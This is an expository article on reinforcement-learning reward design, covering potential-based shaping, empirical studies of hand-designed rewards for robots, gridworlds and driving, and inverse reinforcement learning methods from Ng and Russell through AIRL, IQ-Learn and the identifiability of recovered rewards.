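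The better evidence for potential-based shaping comes from changing the weights. Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of one shaping term at a time, from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. The baseline score changed far less with potential-based terms than with direct ones. When direct terms had heavy weights, the robot held the rewarded posture but ran worse. The upright-torso term was especially harmful because a running torso naturally banks and sways. An engineer who picks a poor weight is therefore more likely to get a usable policy if the term is potential-based.

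The ranking of the other two rewards depends on the measure. Direct shaping scored slightly lower than the baseline alone when measured by the baseline reward, but it corrected the inward-turned legs and followed the commanded speed most closely of the three. The baseline reward did not directly penalise the odd gait, so the score left out something the designers wanted.

Strictly speaking, the potential-based terms in this benchmark didn't preserve the best policy. Jeon and colleagues found that discounting them made learning unstable, so they set γ = 1 in the shaping term while the learning algorithm kept a discount factor of 0.99. The effect of this change is easy to work out:

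Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

With γ = 0.99, the robot receives an exact potential-based reward plus a direct reward equal to one hundredth of the potential. The direct reward is small, which may be why the terms still behaved so differently from direct shaping. The comparison covers one simulated robot, so it doesn't show how large the benefit would be on other robots.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

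Jeon and colleagues tuned their reward weights until the robot ran well, which is the usual method. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. A designer who works this way judges each reward only by the results of the algorithm trained on it, so the final reward may suit only that algorithm.

Booth and colleagues tested this in their food-and-water grid world. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each of 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent not hungry during training. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again.

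The rankings were almost unrelated, with Kendall's τ between 0.04 and 0.12 (1 means identical rankings, and values near 0 mean unrelated ones). One reward function gave −1 for every combination of hunger and thirst except "neither hungry nor thirsty", which earned 0.1. Over 1,000 trials with a discount factor of γ = 0.8, agents trained on it averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger out of 400,000. With γ = 0.99, they averaged about 13,000.

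Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Across four algorithms and 107 expert-written rewards, τ ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward led to 232,055 steps without hunger under the algorithm DDQN but only 107 under A2C. If researchers compare two algorithms on a reward tuned for one of them, the results will therefore tend to favour that algorithm. The same problem can affect a comparison between a hand-designed reward and a learned one if the designer tuned the hand-designed reward on a different algorithm from the one used in the comparison.

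This can also happen with potential-based terms. In a gridworld safety task in *RECREG* (2026), automatically generated potential-based shaping made one algorithm slightly unstable and left it with a suboptimal policy. With another algorithm, the same shaping made the policy collapse to the safest possible behaviour, which earned no reward.

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards for the grid world. Most were graduate students with reinforcement learning experience, and each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Every available algorithm could learn from a plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger, yet 97% of participants added shaping. In 53% of cases, the best policy under the submitted reward failed the task in at least one arrangement of food and water.

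Many participants also abandoned a better reward than the one they submitted. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest arrangement, 15 had tried another that did clearly better under at least one of three standard algorithms. Under DDQN, one participant's discarded reward led to 138,092 steps without hunger, compared with 1,031 for the submitted one. The threshold for "clearly better" was only 20,000 steps out of a million, so some of the 15 differences may be small.

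The most common mistake, made by 83% of participants, was to score each situation by how good it seemed. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever, even though the ranking looks sensible. An agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 on every step. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only a 39% chance of reaching it without becoming thirsty, and once it is both hungry and thirsty, it earns −1 per step. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate.

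The study used one toy problem and a one-hour limit, so a team that spends months on a reward may do better. But the task was also easier than most real ones, because it had four weights and an objective that fits in one line.

### Published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues examined the rewards in 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of the papers in detail, usually with help from the papers' authors. They judged that 13 of the 19 used shaping, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. The lane-change penalty also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Eight of the 13 were among the ten studied in detail, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it preserved the best policy.

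Knox and colleagues could estimate how the reward functions in nine papers would score a car that stays parked and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway. In seven of the nine, the car that crashes would get the higher return.

They then calculated how often a car could crash before its average return fell to that of staying parked. Suppose a reward gives up to 10 points for progress on a 1 km trip and subtracts 20 for a crash. A completed trip returns 10, a crash halfway returns −15, and staying parked returns 0. The car breaks even if it completes 1.5 trips for every crash, or crashes once every 2 km. The designer would have to raise the penalty to a million points for the car to break even at one crash every 100,000 km.

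Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the US and still score higher than a parked car, based on Knox and colleagues' rough estimate of that driver's crash rate. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

Some of this leniency may have been deliberate, because with a large crash penalty, an untrained agent can learn never to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but suggest starting from a competent policy or raising the penalty gradually during training. In either case, the designer would write down the true reward separately and keep it fixed.

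All eight papers whose authors described their design process used trial and error. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the trained policies, and they suspect the designers had noticed such failures and adjusted the reward to remove them. Trial and error lets designers catch failures by watching the agent, but it can also hide a bad reward. A policy may look acceptable in the designer's tests even though a stronger algorithm could find a more dangerous policy that scores higher.

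The review covers papers published between 2017 and 2020, so the proportions it reports may not hold for recent driving systems. The way people design rewards has changed less, and *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) still describes trial and error as common among experts. It proposes deriving measurable outcomes from the task's objectives before fitting any weights.

### Tuning weights with an alignment score

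One way to check a reward before training on it is to compare its rankings with a person's. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this purpose. A person looks at pairs of recorded trajectories and picks the better one in each pair, and the reward ranks the same pairs by return. The score is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs on which they agree and Q the number on which they disagree. X counts the pairs tied only under the reward, and Y those tied only in the person's judgement. If they agree on 12 of 15 pairs, disagree on 3 and have no ties, the score is 9/15, or 0.6. If the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they really want, the score can mislead the designer.

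*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the alignment score helps people design rewards. The researchers asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated task in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad between two flags. All of them saw 15 pairs of video clips, the clip an expert chose in each pair, and the return each clip earned under their current weights. Six also saw the alignment score. The researchers then trained agents on each final reward and measured how often the agents landed on the pad.

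The average success rate was 63% for the group with the score and 20% for the group without it. Participants with the score also reported about 30% less mental workload. They still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times in the other group.

Those averages come from very little data. Without the score, four participants' rewards led to no successful landings and one led to a 99% success rate. With it, the success rates were 0%, 17%, 60%, 99%, 100% and 100%. The reported p-value of 0.042 is for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The score looks promising, but a larger study could easily find a much smaller effect.

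A high alignment score, which measures how closely a reward matches the expert's judgment, didn't guarantee a good policy either. One participant's reward scored 0.62 and led to a 100% success rate, while another's scored 0.73 and led to 17%. The second participant had set every weight to zero except the one for a safe landing. That sparse reward ranked finished trajectories fairly well but gave an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from.

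Muslimani and colleagues also had an algorithm fit the weights to 148 of the expert's choices. Their own fitting method led to a 70% success rate and the standard one to 50%, while the hand-written reward that comes with Lunar Lander led to 100%. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the algorithm raised the weight for progress along the track from the default of 1 to 7, which cut the average best lap from 276.0 to 270.7 seconds. Both experiments used comparisons between trajectories, not demonstrations, so they don't test IRL. They show that an established hand-written reward can be excellent on one task and leave room for improvement on another.

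### Where hand design is strong

The default Lunar Lander reward uses the same eight features that the participants had, so all of them could have written a reward that works. But they had no chance to train an agent and watch it. Muslimani and colleagues left out both training and tools in which a language model writes the reward because they would have taken too long.

Hand design works best when the designer can test many versions of a reward. In *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (2024), the researchers began with a few reward terms, and the simulated robot followed its commands by hopping. Several changes each made it walk instead, including a reward for having a single foot on the ground. The researchers couldn't tell whether the original terms were inadequate or the algorithm had optimised them badly, but they didn't need to know, because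 they could keep adding terms until the robot walked acceptably.

It also helps if the designer can measure the goal. To make a humanoid step more lightly, *ADAPT* (2026) estimated the disturbance at its leg joints when a foot landed and built a reward from that estimate. The new policy had lower peak disturbances than the original, both in simulation and on the real robot. The evaluation used the same quantity as the reward, which favours the new policy, but images of the robot's footfalls also suggested a softer landing.

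A third advantage of legged locomotion is that progress is easy to express at every step, for example as the difference between commanded and actual speed. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) describes engineers defining each reward term and tuning each weight by hand, and points to the potential-based terms of Jeon and colleagues as a way to make this easier. *FORGE* (2026) continues the practice with a humanoid reward that combines terms for following commands with terms for step timing, posture, body height and hand movement.

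It is hard to design a reward for driving on public roads. Real-world trials can end in collisions, and Knox and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula even for progress towards the destination. They also had trouble with passenger comfort. They considered asking passengers to rate each ride, but self-reports are biased, constant surveys would be a nuisance, and the researchers weren't sure exactly what to measure. A good driver can give a passenger a comfortable ride without knowing how to define comfort.

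## How does inverse reinforcement learning turn demonstrations into a reward?

Engineers can record a good driver without defining comfort, but an IRL algorithm must then assume something about how the driver's behaviour relates to a reward. The earliest methods assume that the driver always acts optimally. Most later ones assume only that the driver takes better routes more often than worse ones, which makes finding the reward a statistical fitting problem.

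### Rewards that make the expert optimal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell start with the case where the algorithm knows the dynamics and the expert's action in every state. The reward depends only on the state, so the agent gets the same immediate reward whatever it does next. Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, uses this for a short proof. The current reward drops out of the comparison between actions, so an action is optimal if the states it leads to are, on average, at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. In matrix form, as The Gradient gives it, the expert is optimal if and only if every entry of

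(P\* − P_a)(I − γP\*)⁻¹R

is zero or more for every other action a. R lists the reward of each state, P\* holds the transition probabilities under the expert's actions, and P_a holds those under action a. The product (I − γP\*)⁻¹R is the value of each state under the expert's policy.

Many rewards can make an expert's behaviour optimal. If the expert always steps right in the four-state corridor, one such reward is 1 in state 3 and 0 elsewhere. Another is −1 in states 0, 1 and 2 and 0 in state 3. A reward of 0 everywhere also qualifies, because no action is then worse than any other. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy.

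The algorithm uses two rules of thumb to choose among the candidate rewards. It favours a reward with a large gap between the value of the expert's action and that of the next-best action, and it penalises the total size of the rewards. With a cap on each reward, the problem is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently. A heavier penalty leaves fewer states with any reward. The gap rule excludes the all-zero reward unless the penalty is too heavy, but the demonstrations provide no evidence for the rule itself. Even if an expert is almost indifferent between two actions, the algorithm will still look for a reward that separates them.

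The condition also doesn't allow for mistakes or changes of mind. If the farmer takes one route on 80% of her trips and another on 20%, any reward that meets the condition must make both routes optimal, and therefore equal in value.

### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng avoid the problem of choosing a reward by aiming for the expert's performance instead. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s), with unknown weights w. The *feature expectations* of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy collects on average:

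μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Because the reward is linear in the features, the expected return of a policy is w·μ(π). If the learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, then

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

for any weights whose length is at most 1. A policy that matches the expert's features therefore matches the expert's return, whatever the weights are, and the algorithm never has to identify them.

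To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng alternate between choosing a reward and training a policy on it. In their projection method, the reward weights are the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's current ones, so the reward favours features the learner has less of than the expert. A reinforcement learning algorithm finds the best policy for those weights. The method then mixes the new policy with the earlier ones to bring the learner's feature expectations as close as possible to the expert's, and repeats.

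Suppose the field has four routes, each described by two features, discounted steps in mud and discounted steps beside seedlings. The muddy route has features (2, 0), the route beside the seedlings has (0, 2), and a long way round has (0, 0). The farmer always takes the fourth route, which passes briefly through mud and beside seedlings and has features (0.5, 0.5). If the robot starts on the muddy route, the loop runs as follows.

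| Round | Weights on mud and seedlings | Best route for those weights | Features of the closest mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5, 0.5 | (0, 2), past the seedlings | (1, 1) |
| 2 | −0.5, −0.5 | (0, 0), the long way round | (0.5, 0.5) |

After two rounds, the mixture matches the farmer's counts exactly, though the robot never drives her route. It takes the long way on half its trips, drives through the mud on a quarter and brushes past the seedlings on a quarter. If she cares only about mud and seedlings, and in proportion to these counts, the mixture is as good as her driving on average. But she may have chosen her route because it is the shortest, and length is not among the features. Abbeel and Ng show that the mixture's shortfall in reward is at most proportional to the largest error in the linear approximation of the reward, so leaving out an important feature can make the mixture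 much worse than her driving.

Their theorem also bounds the number of rounds and the number of demonstrations. With k features, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k / δ)

demonstrations to get within ε of the expert's return with probability 1 − δ. For ten features, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and an error of a tenth of the largest possible return, that comes to about 12,000. This is a worst-case figure, and a real task may need far fewer, but it explains why designers try to keep the list of features short.

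The algorithm returns a collection of policies. A designer can inspect them and pick an acceptable one, or use a mixture of them. The reward weights from each round are intermediate results, and Abbeel and Ng warn that they need not resemble the expert's reward.

### Treating the expert's choices as probabilities

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that matching features is ambiguous too, since many different mixtures have the same totals. They choose the most random distribution over routes that still matches the expert's features, so that the model contains no preference beyond those the features require. When the dynamics are deterministic, this distribution has a simple form:

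P(route) = exp(w·f) / Z

Here f holds the route's feature totals and Z is the sum of exp(w·f) over all routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and a route's probability falls exponentially as its reward falls. The model can therefore fit demonstrations from a farmer who usually, but not always, takes the better route.

Suppose the farmer can take route A, which is 4 km long and dry, or route B, which is 2 km long with one patch of mud. She takes A 80% of the time. Z cancels when we divide one probability by the other:

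P(A) / P(B) = exp(2w_length − w_mud) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

so 2w_length − w_mud = log 4 = 1.386. An infinite number of weights satisfy this equation. She may dislike mud and not care about distance, with weights of 0 for length and −1.386 for mud. She may dislike both, with −1 and −3.386.

Now suppose she also chooses between a dry route of 5 km and a 2 km route with one patch, and splits her trips evenly. This gives 3w_length − w_mud = 0. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives w_length = −1.386 and therefore w_mud = −4.158, so one patch of mud is as bad as 3 km of driving. With these weights, the planner can compare a 7 km dry route with a 3 km route that has two patches, even though the farmer has never faced that choice.

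For larger problems, the algorithm fits the weights by maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations, which is the sum of log P(route) over the recorded trips. The gradient, averaged over trips, is

average features of the demonstrations − average features under the current model.

If the expert drives through less mud than the model predicts, the algorithm lowers the weight on mud. It stops when the expert's and the model's averages agree, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also applies to the fitted model. When the dynamics are deterministic, the problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

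With too few demonstrations, following the gradient can lead to the wrong weights. Suppose we use only the first choice and start with both weights at 0, so that the model gives each route a probability of 0.5. The farmer's trips average 3.6 km and 0.2 mud patches, while the model's average 3 km and 0.5 patches, so the gradient is 0.6 for length and −0.3 for mud. Following the gradient until it reaches zero gives weights of about 0.55 and −0.28, which fit the 80% perfectly. But the weight on length is positive, so given dry routes of 2 km and 6 km, this model predicts that the farmer takes the longer one about 90% of the time. With the weights from both choices, the prediction is 0.4%.

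The overall size of the weights determines how consistently the model farmer chooses the route with the higher reward. If both weights are multiplied by ten, a mud patch still counts as much as 3 km, but the model farmer becomes almost perfectly consistent. An agent that maximises the recovered reward ignores the size of the weights and takes route A on every trip, while the farmer takes it on four trips in five.

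Listing every route is impossible on a real map, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the model's average features in two passes. The backward pass starts from the destination and adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the paths from each state. These sums determine the probability of each action in that state. The forward pass starts from the origin and uses those probabilities to compute how often the model visits each state.

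They fitted the model to GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. The map had over 300,000 road segments, and 22 features described road types, speeds, lanes and turns. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and tested on the remaining 7,403. On average, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. A hand-written cost function based on expected travel time reached 72.4%, and an earlier IRL method, maximum margin planning, reached 75.3%.

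This measure favours IRL because it is based on agreement with human behaviour. The hand-written cost was also easy to beat, since it included only travel time at a speed set by the road, with no penalty for turns. The result supports using a learned cost to predict taxi routes, but it doesn't establish that the predicted routes were better.

When an action can have several outcomes, the 2008 model overvalues gambles because it weights the action by the average of the exponentiated rewards. For example, a safe action worth 0 and a gamble equally likely to give 2 or −2 have the same average reward, but the model predicts that an expert chooses the gamble 79% of the time. Ziebart and colleagues derived the model for random dynamics as an approximation, assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour. This assumption is reasonable on roads, but not in a field where mud may trap the robot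 permanently.

A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, averages over the outcomes before exponentiating. It replaces the ordinary value of a state with a "soft" value:

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

The sum is over actions, and the expert takes action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). The safe action and the gamble above are then equally likely. This framework also removes one of Ng and Russell's degenerate solutions. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that a constant reward can no longer explain every behaviour once the model includes entropy. In the two-route example, zero weights predict an even split between the routes, but the farmer's trips aren't evenly split.

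### Replacing features with a neural network

All these methods depend on someone choosing the features. According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), one of the first neural versions instead learned rewards from pixels, but only in gridworlds. A robot arm is much harder, because nobody can sum over all its possible motions to compute the normalizing constant Z, and the dynamics are often unknown.

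*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) estimates Z from samples. A neural network assigns a cost c to each trajectory, and the model gives the trajectory a probability proportional to exp(−c). The robot samples trajectories by running its current policy, and each one counts towards Z with weight exp(−c)/q, where q is the probability that the policy would produce it. If the policy rarely produces a low-cost trajectory, each sample of it gets a large weight to compensate for its rarity. The network's update then compares demonstrated with sampled trajectories, as the gradient above compares their features.

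The estimate is most accurate when the samples are distributed in proportion to exp(−c), where c is the cost. A maximum-entropy policy trained on that cost would produce samples with this distribution, so Finn and colleagues alternate between updating the cost and improving the policy, and each step makes the other easier. They use the same samples for both steps, so updating the cost requires no extra trials on the robot.

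Finn and colleagues used the method to teach a PR2 robot to place a dish gently in a rack, with no hand-specified cost features. The network that represents the cost is so flexible that it can fit a few demonstrations in many ways, so they had to add penalties that favour simple costs. The method returns both a cost function and a controller, and they suggest keeping the controller when the demonstrations are too few to determine a cost that works everywhere.

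### A classifier as the reward

In 2016, Ho and Ermon introduced *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which is probably the best-known form of adversarial imitation. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, write the objective behind it as

min over π, max over r: E_expert[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) − ψ(r).

The inner step finds the reward r that most favours the demonstrations over the current policy π. The term ψ(r) penalises unsuitable rewards, such as very large ones. The outer step finds the policy that minimises the expert's advantage, and the entropy H(π) encourages varied actions. If r can be any function, this is equivalent to making the policy visit states and take actions as often as the expert does. The choice of ψ determines how the method measures the remaining difference.

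GAIL uses a ψ that turns the inner step into ordinary classification. A network D(s, a) estimates the probability that a step came from the demonstrations and not from the policy. It trains by maximising

E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))],

and the policy receives a reward such as −log(1 − D(s, a)), which is high for steps that pass as the expert's.

If we treat the farmer's two routes as two actions, and the robot currently takes each half the time, the best possible classifier gives route A a score of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or 0.62, and route B a score of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or 0.29. The rewards are then 0.96 for A and 0.34 for B, so the robot takes A more often. Once it takes A 80% of the time, as the farmer does, the classifier can no longer distinguish the two drivers, so it outputs 0.5 for both routes and both rewards are 0.69.

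The reward has served its purpose, but it no longer contains any information about what the farmer prefers. For this reason, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) argue in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that GAIL's classifier is unsuitable as a reward for training anything new. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis classify GAIL and its descendants as imitation rather than IRL. In practice the classifier rarely reaches this point, and researchers on legged robots have used such classifiers as style rewards, but GAIL itself is a method for learning a policy.

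Fu and colleagues changed the form of the classifier so that something useful remains at the end. In their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), it is

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where f is a learned function and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes the action. The algorithm knows that probability, so it doesn't have to learn it. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). Training again ends with D = 0.5 everywhere, but this now requires exp(f) to equal the expert's action probabilities. For the two routes, f is log 0.8 for A and log 0.2 for B. The difference is 1.386, the same number that the maximum-entropy model found.

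In a task with many steps, this f is the expert's *advantage*, meaning how much better an action is than the expert's average from that state. The advantage depends on where each action leads, so it mixes the expert's goals with the dynamics of the place where the expert was working. To separate the two, Fu and colleagues split f into

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The last two terms are a potential-based shaping reward with h as the potential. During training, h can learn the shaping part, and the designer keeps only g as the reward. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward and h equals the optimal value function, each up to an additive constant, if the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic and meet a further condition on how states connect.

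On standard control tasks where nothing changed after training, AIRL performed about as well as GAIL, so a designer who needs a policy only for the setting in the demonstrations gains little from AIRL's extra structure. Fu and colleagues designed AIRL for settings where the dynamics change, and it did much better than GAIL in their tests of that kind.

### One function for both reward and policy

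Adversarial methods have to train two networks against each other, and the results can depend heavily on small implementation choices. Garg and colleagues remove the contest by learning only a soft Q-function. The policy follows from it directly, since the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q). So does the reward, if we rearrange the equation for soft Q-values:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]

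Suppose an agent can go left or right, with Q-values of 1 and 2. It goes right with probability e² / (e + e²), or 73%. If going right leads to a state with a soft value of 1.5 and γ is 0.9, the implied reward for that step is 2 − 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.65.

IQ-Learn then solves a single maximisation problem over Q:

E_expert[φ(Q(s, a) − γV(s′))] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)]

The first part of the objective raises the implied reward of the expert's steps, and a concave function φ limits the benefit of making that reward ever larger. The second part lowers the value of the starting states. That value would be high if the agent could do well by departing from the demonstrations, so the best solution gives high rewards to the expert's steps and to few others. The objective is concave in Q and can be added to an existing soft Q-learning program in fewer than 15 lines.

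Garg and colleagues report that IQ-Learn scored three to seven times as high as earlier imitation methods on Atari games, with a third of the environment steps. On standard benchmarks, its implied rewards correlated strongly with the tasks' built-in ones. This correlation is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well a policy trained from scratch on those rewards would perform. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, caution that rewards derived from Q-values depend on the environment's dynamics and may transfer poorly when the dynamics change.

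| Method | Main output | Can a designer reuse the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's linear programme | Reward | Yes, but rules of thumb help to select it |
| Abbeel and Ng's projection method | Set of policies | Not intended for reuse |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Reward weights | Yes, wherever the same features apply |
| Guided cost learning | Cost function and controller | Yes, if the demonstrations cover enough of the task |
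| GAIL | Policy | No |
| AIRL | Policy and state-only reward g | Yes, this is its purpose |
| IQ-Learn | Q-function, which gives both policy and reward | Yes, with most confidence under the same dynamics |

### The cost of solving a problem inside a problem

To test a candidate reward, an IRL algorithm must determine how an agent would behave under it. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does this by finding the best policy from scratch in every round. If training one policy takes a million steps and the reward needs 50 updates, the algorithm takes 50 million steps, compared with one million for a good hand-written reward.

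The comparison understates how much training hand design takes. Most of the experts whom Booth and colleagues surveyed had reached their latest reward by trial and error, and they had to train a new policy to test each revision. A designer who revises a reward 50 times runs much the same loop as the algorithm, but makes the updates by hand. Papers usually report the training steps for only the final hand-written reward, not for the earlier versions.

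Guided cost learning was an early method that shortened the loop by updating the cost function after each small improvement in the policy, without waiting for the best policy. Chen and colleagues describe a family of recent methods that similarly alternate one round of policy improvement with one gradient step on the reward. But because the policy is always somewhat out of date, the algorithm may change the reward in response to mistakes that further training would have removed.

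Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by limiting how much the reward can change in each update. They prove that small enough updates always increase the likelihood of the demonstrations if the algorithm can compute the best policy for each reward exactly. Their practical algorithm, PIRO, can't compute it exactly, and it uses adaptive step sizes instead of the very small ones in the theory. On simulated control and robotics tasks, PIRO matched or beat earlier IRL methods at imitating the expert and recovering the reward, and its training was more stable.

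Another way to save steps is to make the inner problem easier. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Swamy and colleagues start the learner in states taken from the demonstrations. A robot that starts one step from the gate soon learns to reach it, and can use what it learned when it starts two steps away. In the worst case, exploration time grows exponentially with the length of the task, and starting from the expert's states removes this exponential growth. The method requires a simulator or another way to place the agent in a chosen state.

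IQ-Learn avoids the inner problem because every Q-function determines its own policy. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to Bayesian IRL, which starts with a probability distribution over rewards and updates it with each demonstration. Earlier Bayesian methods often had to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward, so they worked only on small tasks. Bajgar and colleagues instead learn a distribution over Q-values and convert it into a distribution over rewards. Recovering a reward from its Q-values takes one subtraction, rather than the full run of reinforcement learning needed to compute optimal Q-values from a reward. They tested the method on gridworlds, Lunar Lander, highway driving and two Atari games, and it was the first Bayesian IRL method to train from raw pixels.

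When there are few demonstrations, a distribution over weights is more informative than a single answer. From the farmer's first choice alone, the gradient method gave a weight of 0.55 on length, which implies that she enjoys long drives. A Bayesian method would return a range of weights along the line 2w_length − w_mud = 1.386, with the most probability on those that seemed plausible beforehand. It could also identify which further demonstration would narrow the range most, such as a choice between two dry routes of different lengths.

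## Many rewards explain the same behaviour, so does the recovered one work in new conditions?

More demonstrations would show how much the farmer dislikes mud compared with distance, but they can't fully determine her reward, because different rewards can lead to exactly the same driving in her field. This is called *reward ambiguity*, and potential-based shaping is one of its sources.

An optimal expert behaves the same way under a reward and under a potential-shaped version of it. An expert who sometimes errs, as in the maximum-entropy model, makes the same errors equally often under both. A designer can therefore add this shaping by hand without changing the optimal policy, but an IRL algorithm can't use the expert's behaviour to tell the two rewards apart.

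### How much perfect demonstrations leave open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how many rewards fit. They assume that the expert follows the maximum-entropy model and that the observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the exact probability of every action. Take any function v that gives each state a number. If the expert's randomness has a scale of 1, the reward

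r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

makes the expert's policy π optimal and makes v its value function. The last two terms are potential-based shaping with −v as the potential. Since any v will do, the demonstrations contain no information about how valuable each state is to the expert.

Counting gives the same answer. A field with 100 cells and four moves has 400 rewards, one for each move in each cell. The four probabilities in a cell add up to 1, so the farmer's policy supplies three independent numbers per cell, or 300 in total. This leaves 100 numbers undetermined, one value of v for each cell.

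A perfectly consistent expert reveals even less, because her choices show which action is best in each state but not how much worse the other actions are.

### A reward attached to the controls

This ambiguity doesn't matter if the policy will run in the setting where the expert gave the demonstrations. Suppose a robot in a hallway can press "left" to enter room L or "right" to enter room R, and the true reward is 1 for entering R. The expert always presses "right". A reward of 1 for entering R and a reward of 1 for pressing "right" explain this behaviour equally well.

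Now an electrician swaps the controls, so that "right" leads to L.

| Recovered reward | New policy | True score before the swap | True score after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for pressing "right" | Presses "right" | 1 | 0 |
| 1 for entering room R | Presses whichever button leads to R | 1 | 1 |

After the swap, the agent trained on the first reward gets the maximum score on that reward and zero on the true one. More demonstrations with the old controls wouldn't have prevented this.

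Fu and colleagues explain how shaping can cause the same failure. When a designer writes potential-based shaping by hand, the program computes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from the state s′ that the agent actually reaches, so the term stays harmless if the dynamics change. A recovered reward that depends only on the state and action does not take s′ as an input, so its shaping is still based on the state that the action led to under the old dynamics.

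In the four-state corridor, with the optimal value function as the potential, such a reward would be a table that gives 0 for pressing "right" and a negative number for pressing "left" in every state. With the original controls, an agent trained on this table walks to the end. If we swap the controls, it still presses "right", which now pushes it against the wall in state 0, and it stays there forever without being penalised. The same shaping written by hand would lead the agent to the end under either set of controls.

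Cao and colleagues connect this problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of economic models. Lucas argued that how people behave under one government policy poorly predicts how they will behave under another, because people adjust to the change. Predicting their new behaviour requires a model of their underlying preferences.

### What a second environment or discount factor adds

If the expert also demonstrates with the swapped controls, she presses "left", and the reward for pressing "right" no longer explains her behaviour. Cao and colleagues proved that demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to an additive constant, as long as the expert has the same reward in both. Demonstrations in a single environment can also be enough if they are given under two different discount factors.

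Observing an expert under different discount factors helps identify the reward, because changing the discount factor changes the weight of later rewards but not immediate ones. For example, an expert may choose between a reward of x now and a reward of y one step later, with the episode ending after either reward. In the maximum-entropy model, the log of the odds that she takes x is x − γy. With γ = 0.9, she takes x 31% of the time, so x − 0.9y = −0.8. Both x = 1, y = 2 and x = 0, y = 0.89 satisfy this equation. With γ = 0.5, she takes x half the time, so x − 0.5y = 0. Only x = 1, y = 2 satisfies both equations.

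*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses shaping to restate how different two environments must be to identify the true reward. Identification fails if the observer can choose a potential for each environment so that shaping the true reward gives the same wrong reward in both. Two identical environments fail this test because any potential works in both. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments with different dynamics and discount factors.

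These theorems require information that most projects lack. The observer must know each discount factor, but a person's discount factor isn't given. A farmer can drive in a second field, but she can't easily drive as if she cared half as much about the future. The results also assume that the observer knows her exact action probabilities, but a real dataset might contain only a dozen drives, too few to determine them exactly.

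### Which ambiguity matters for which use

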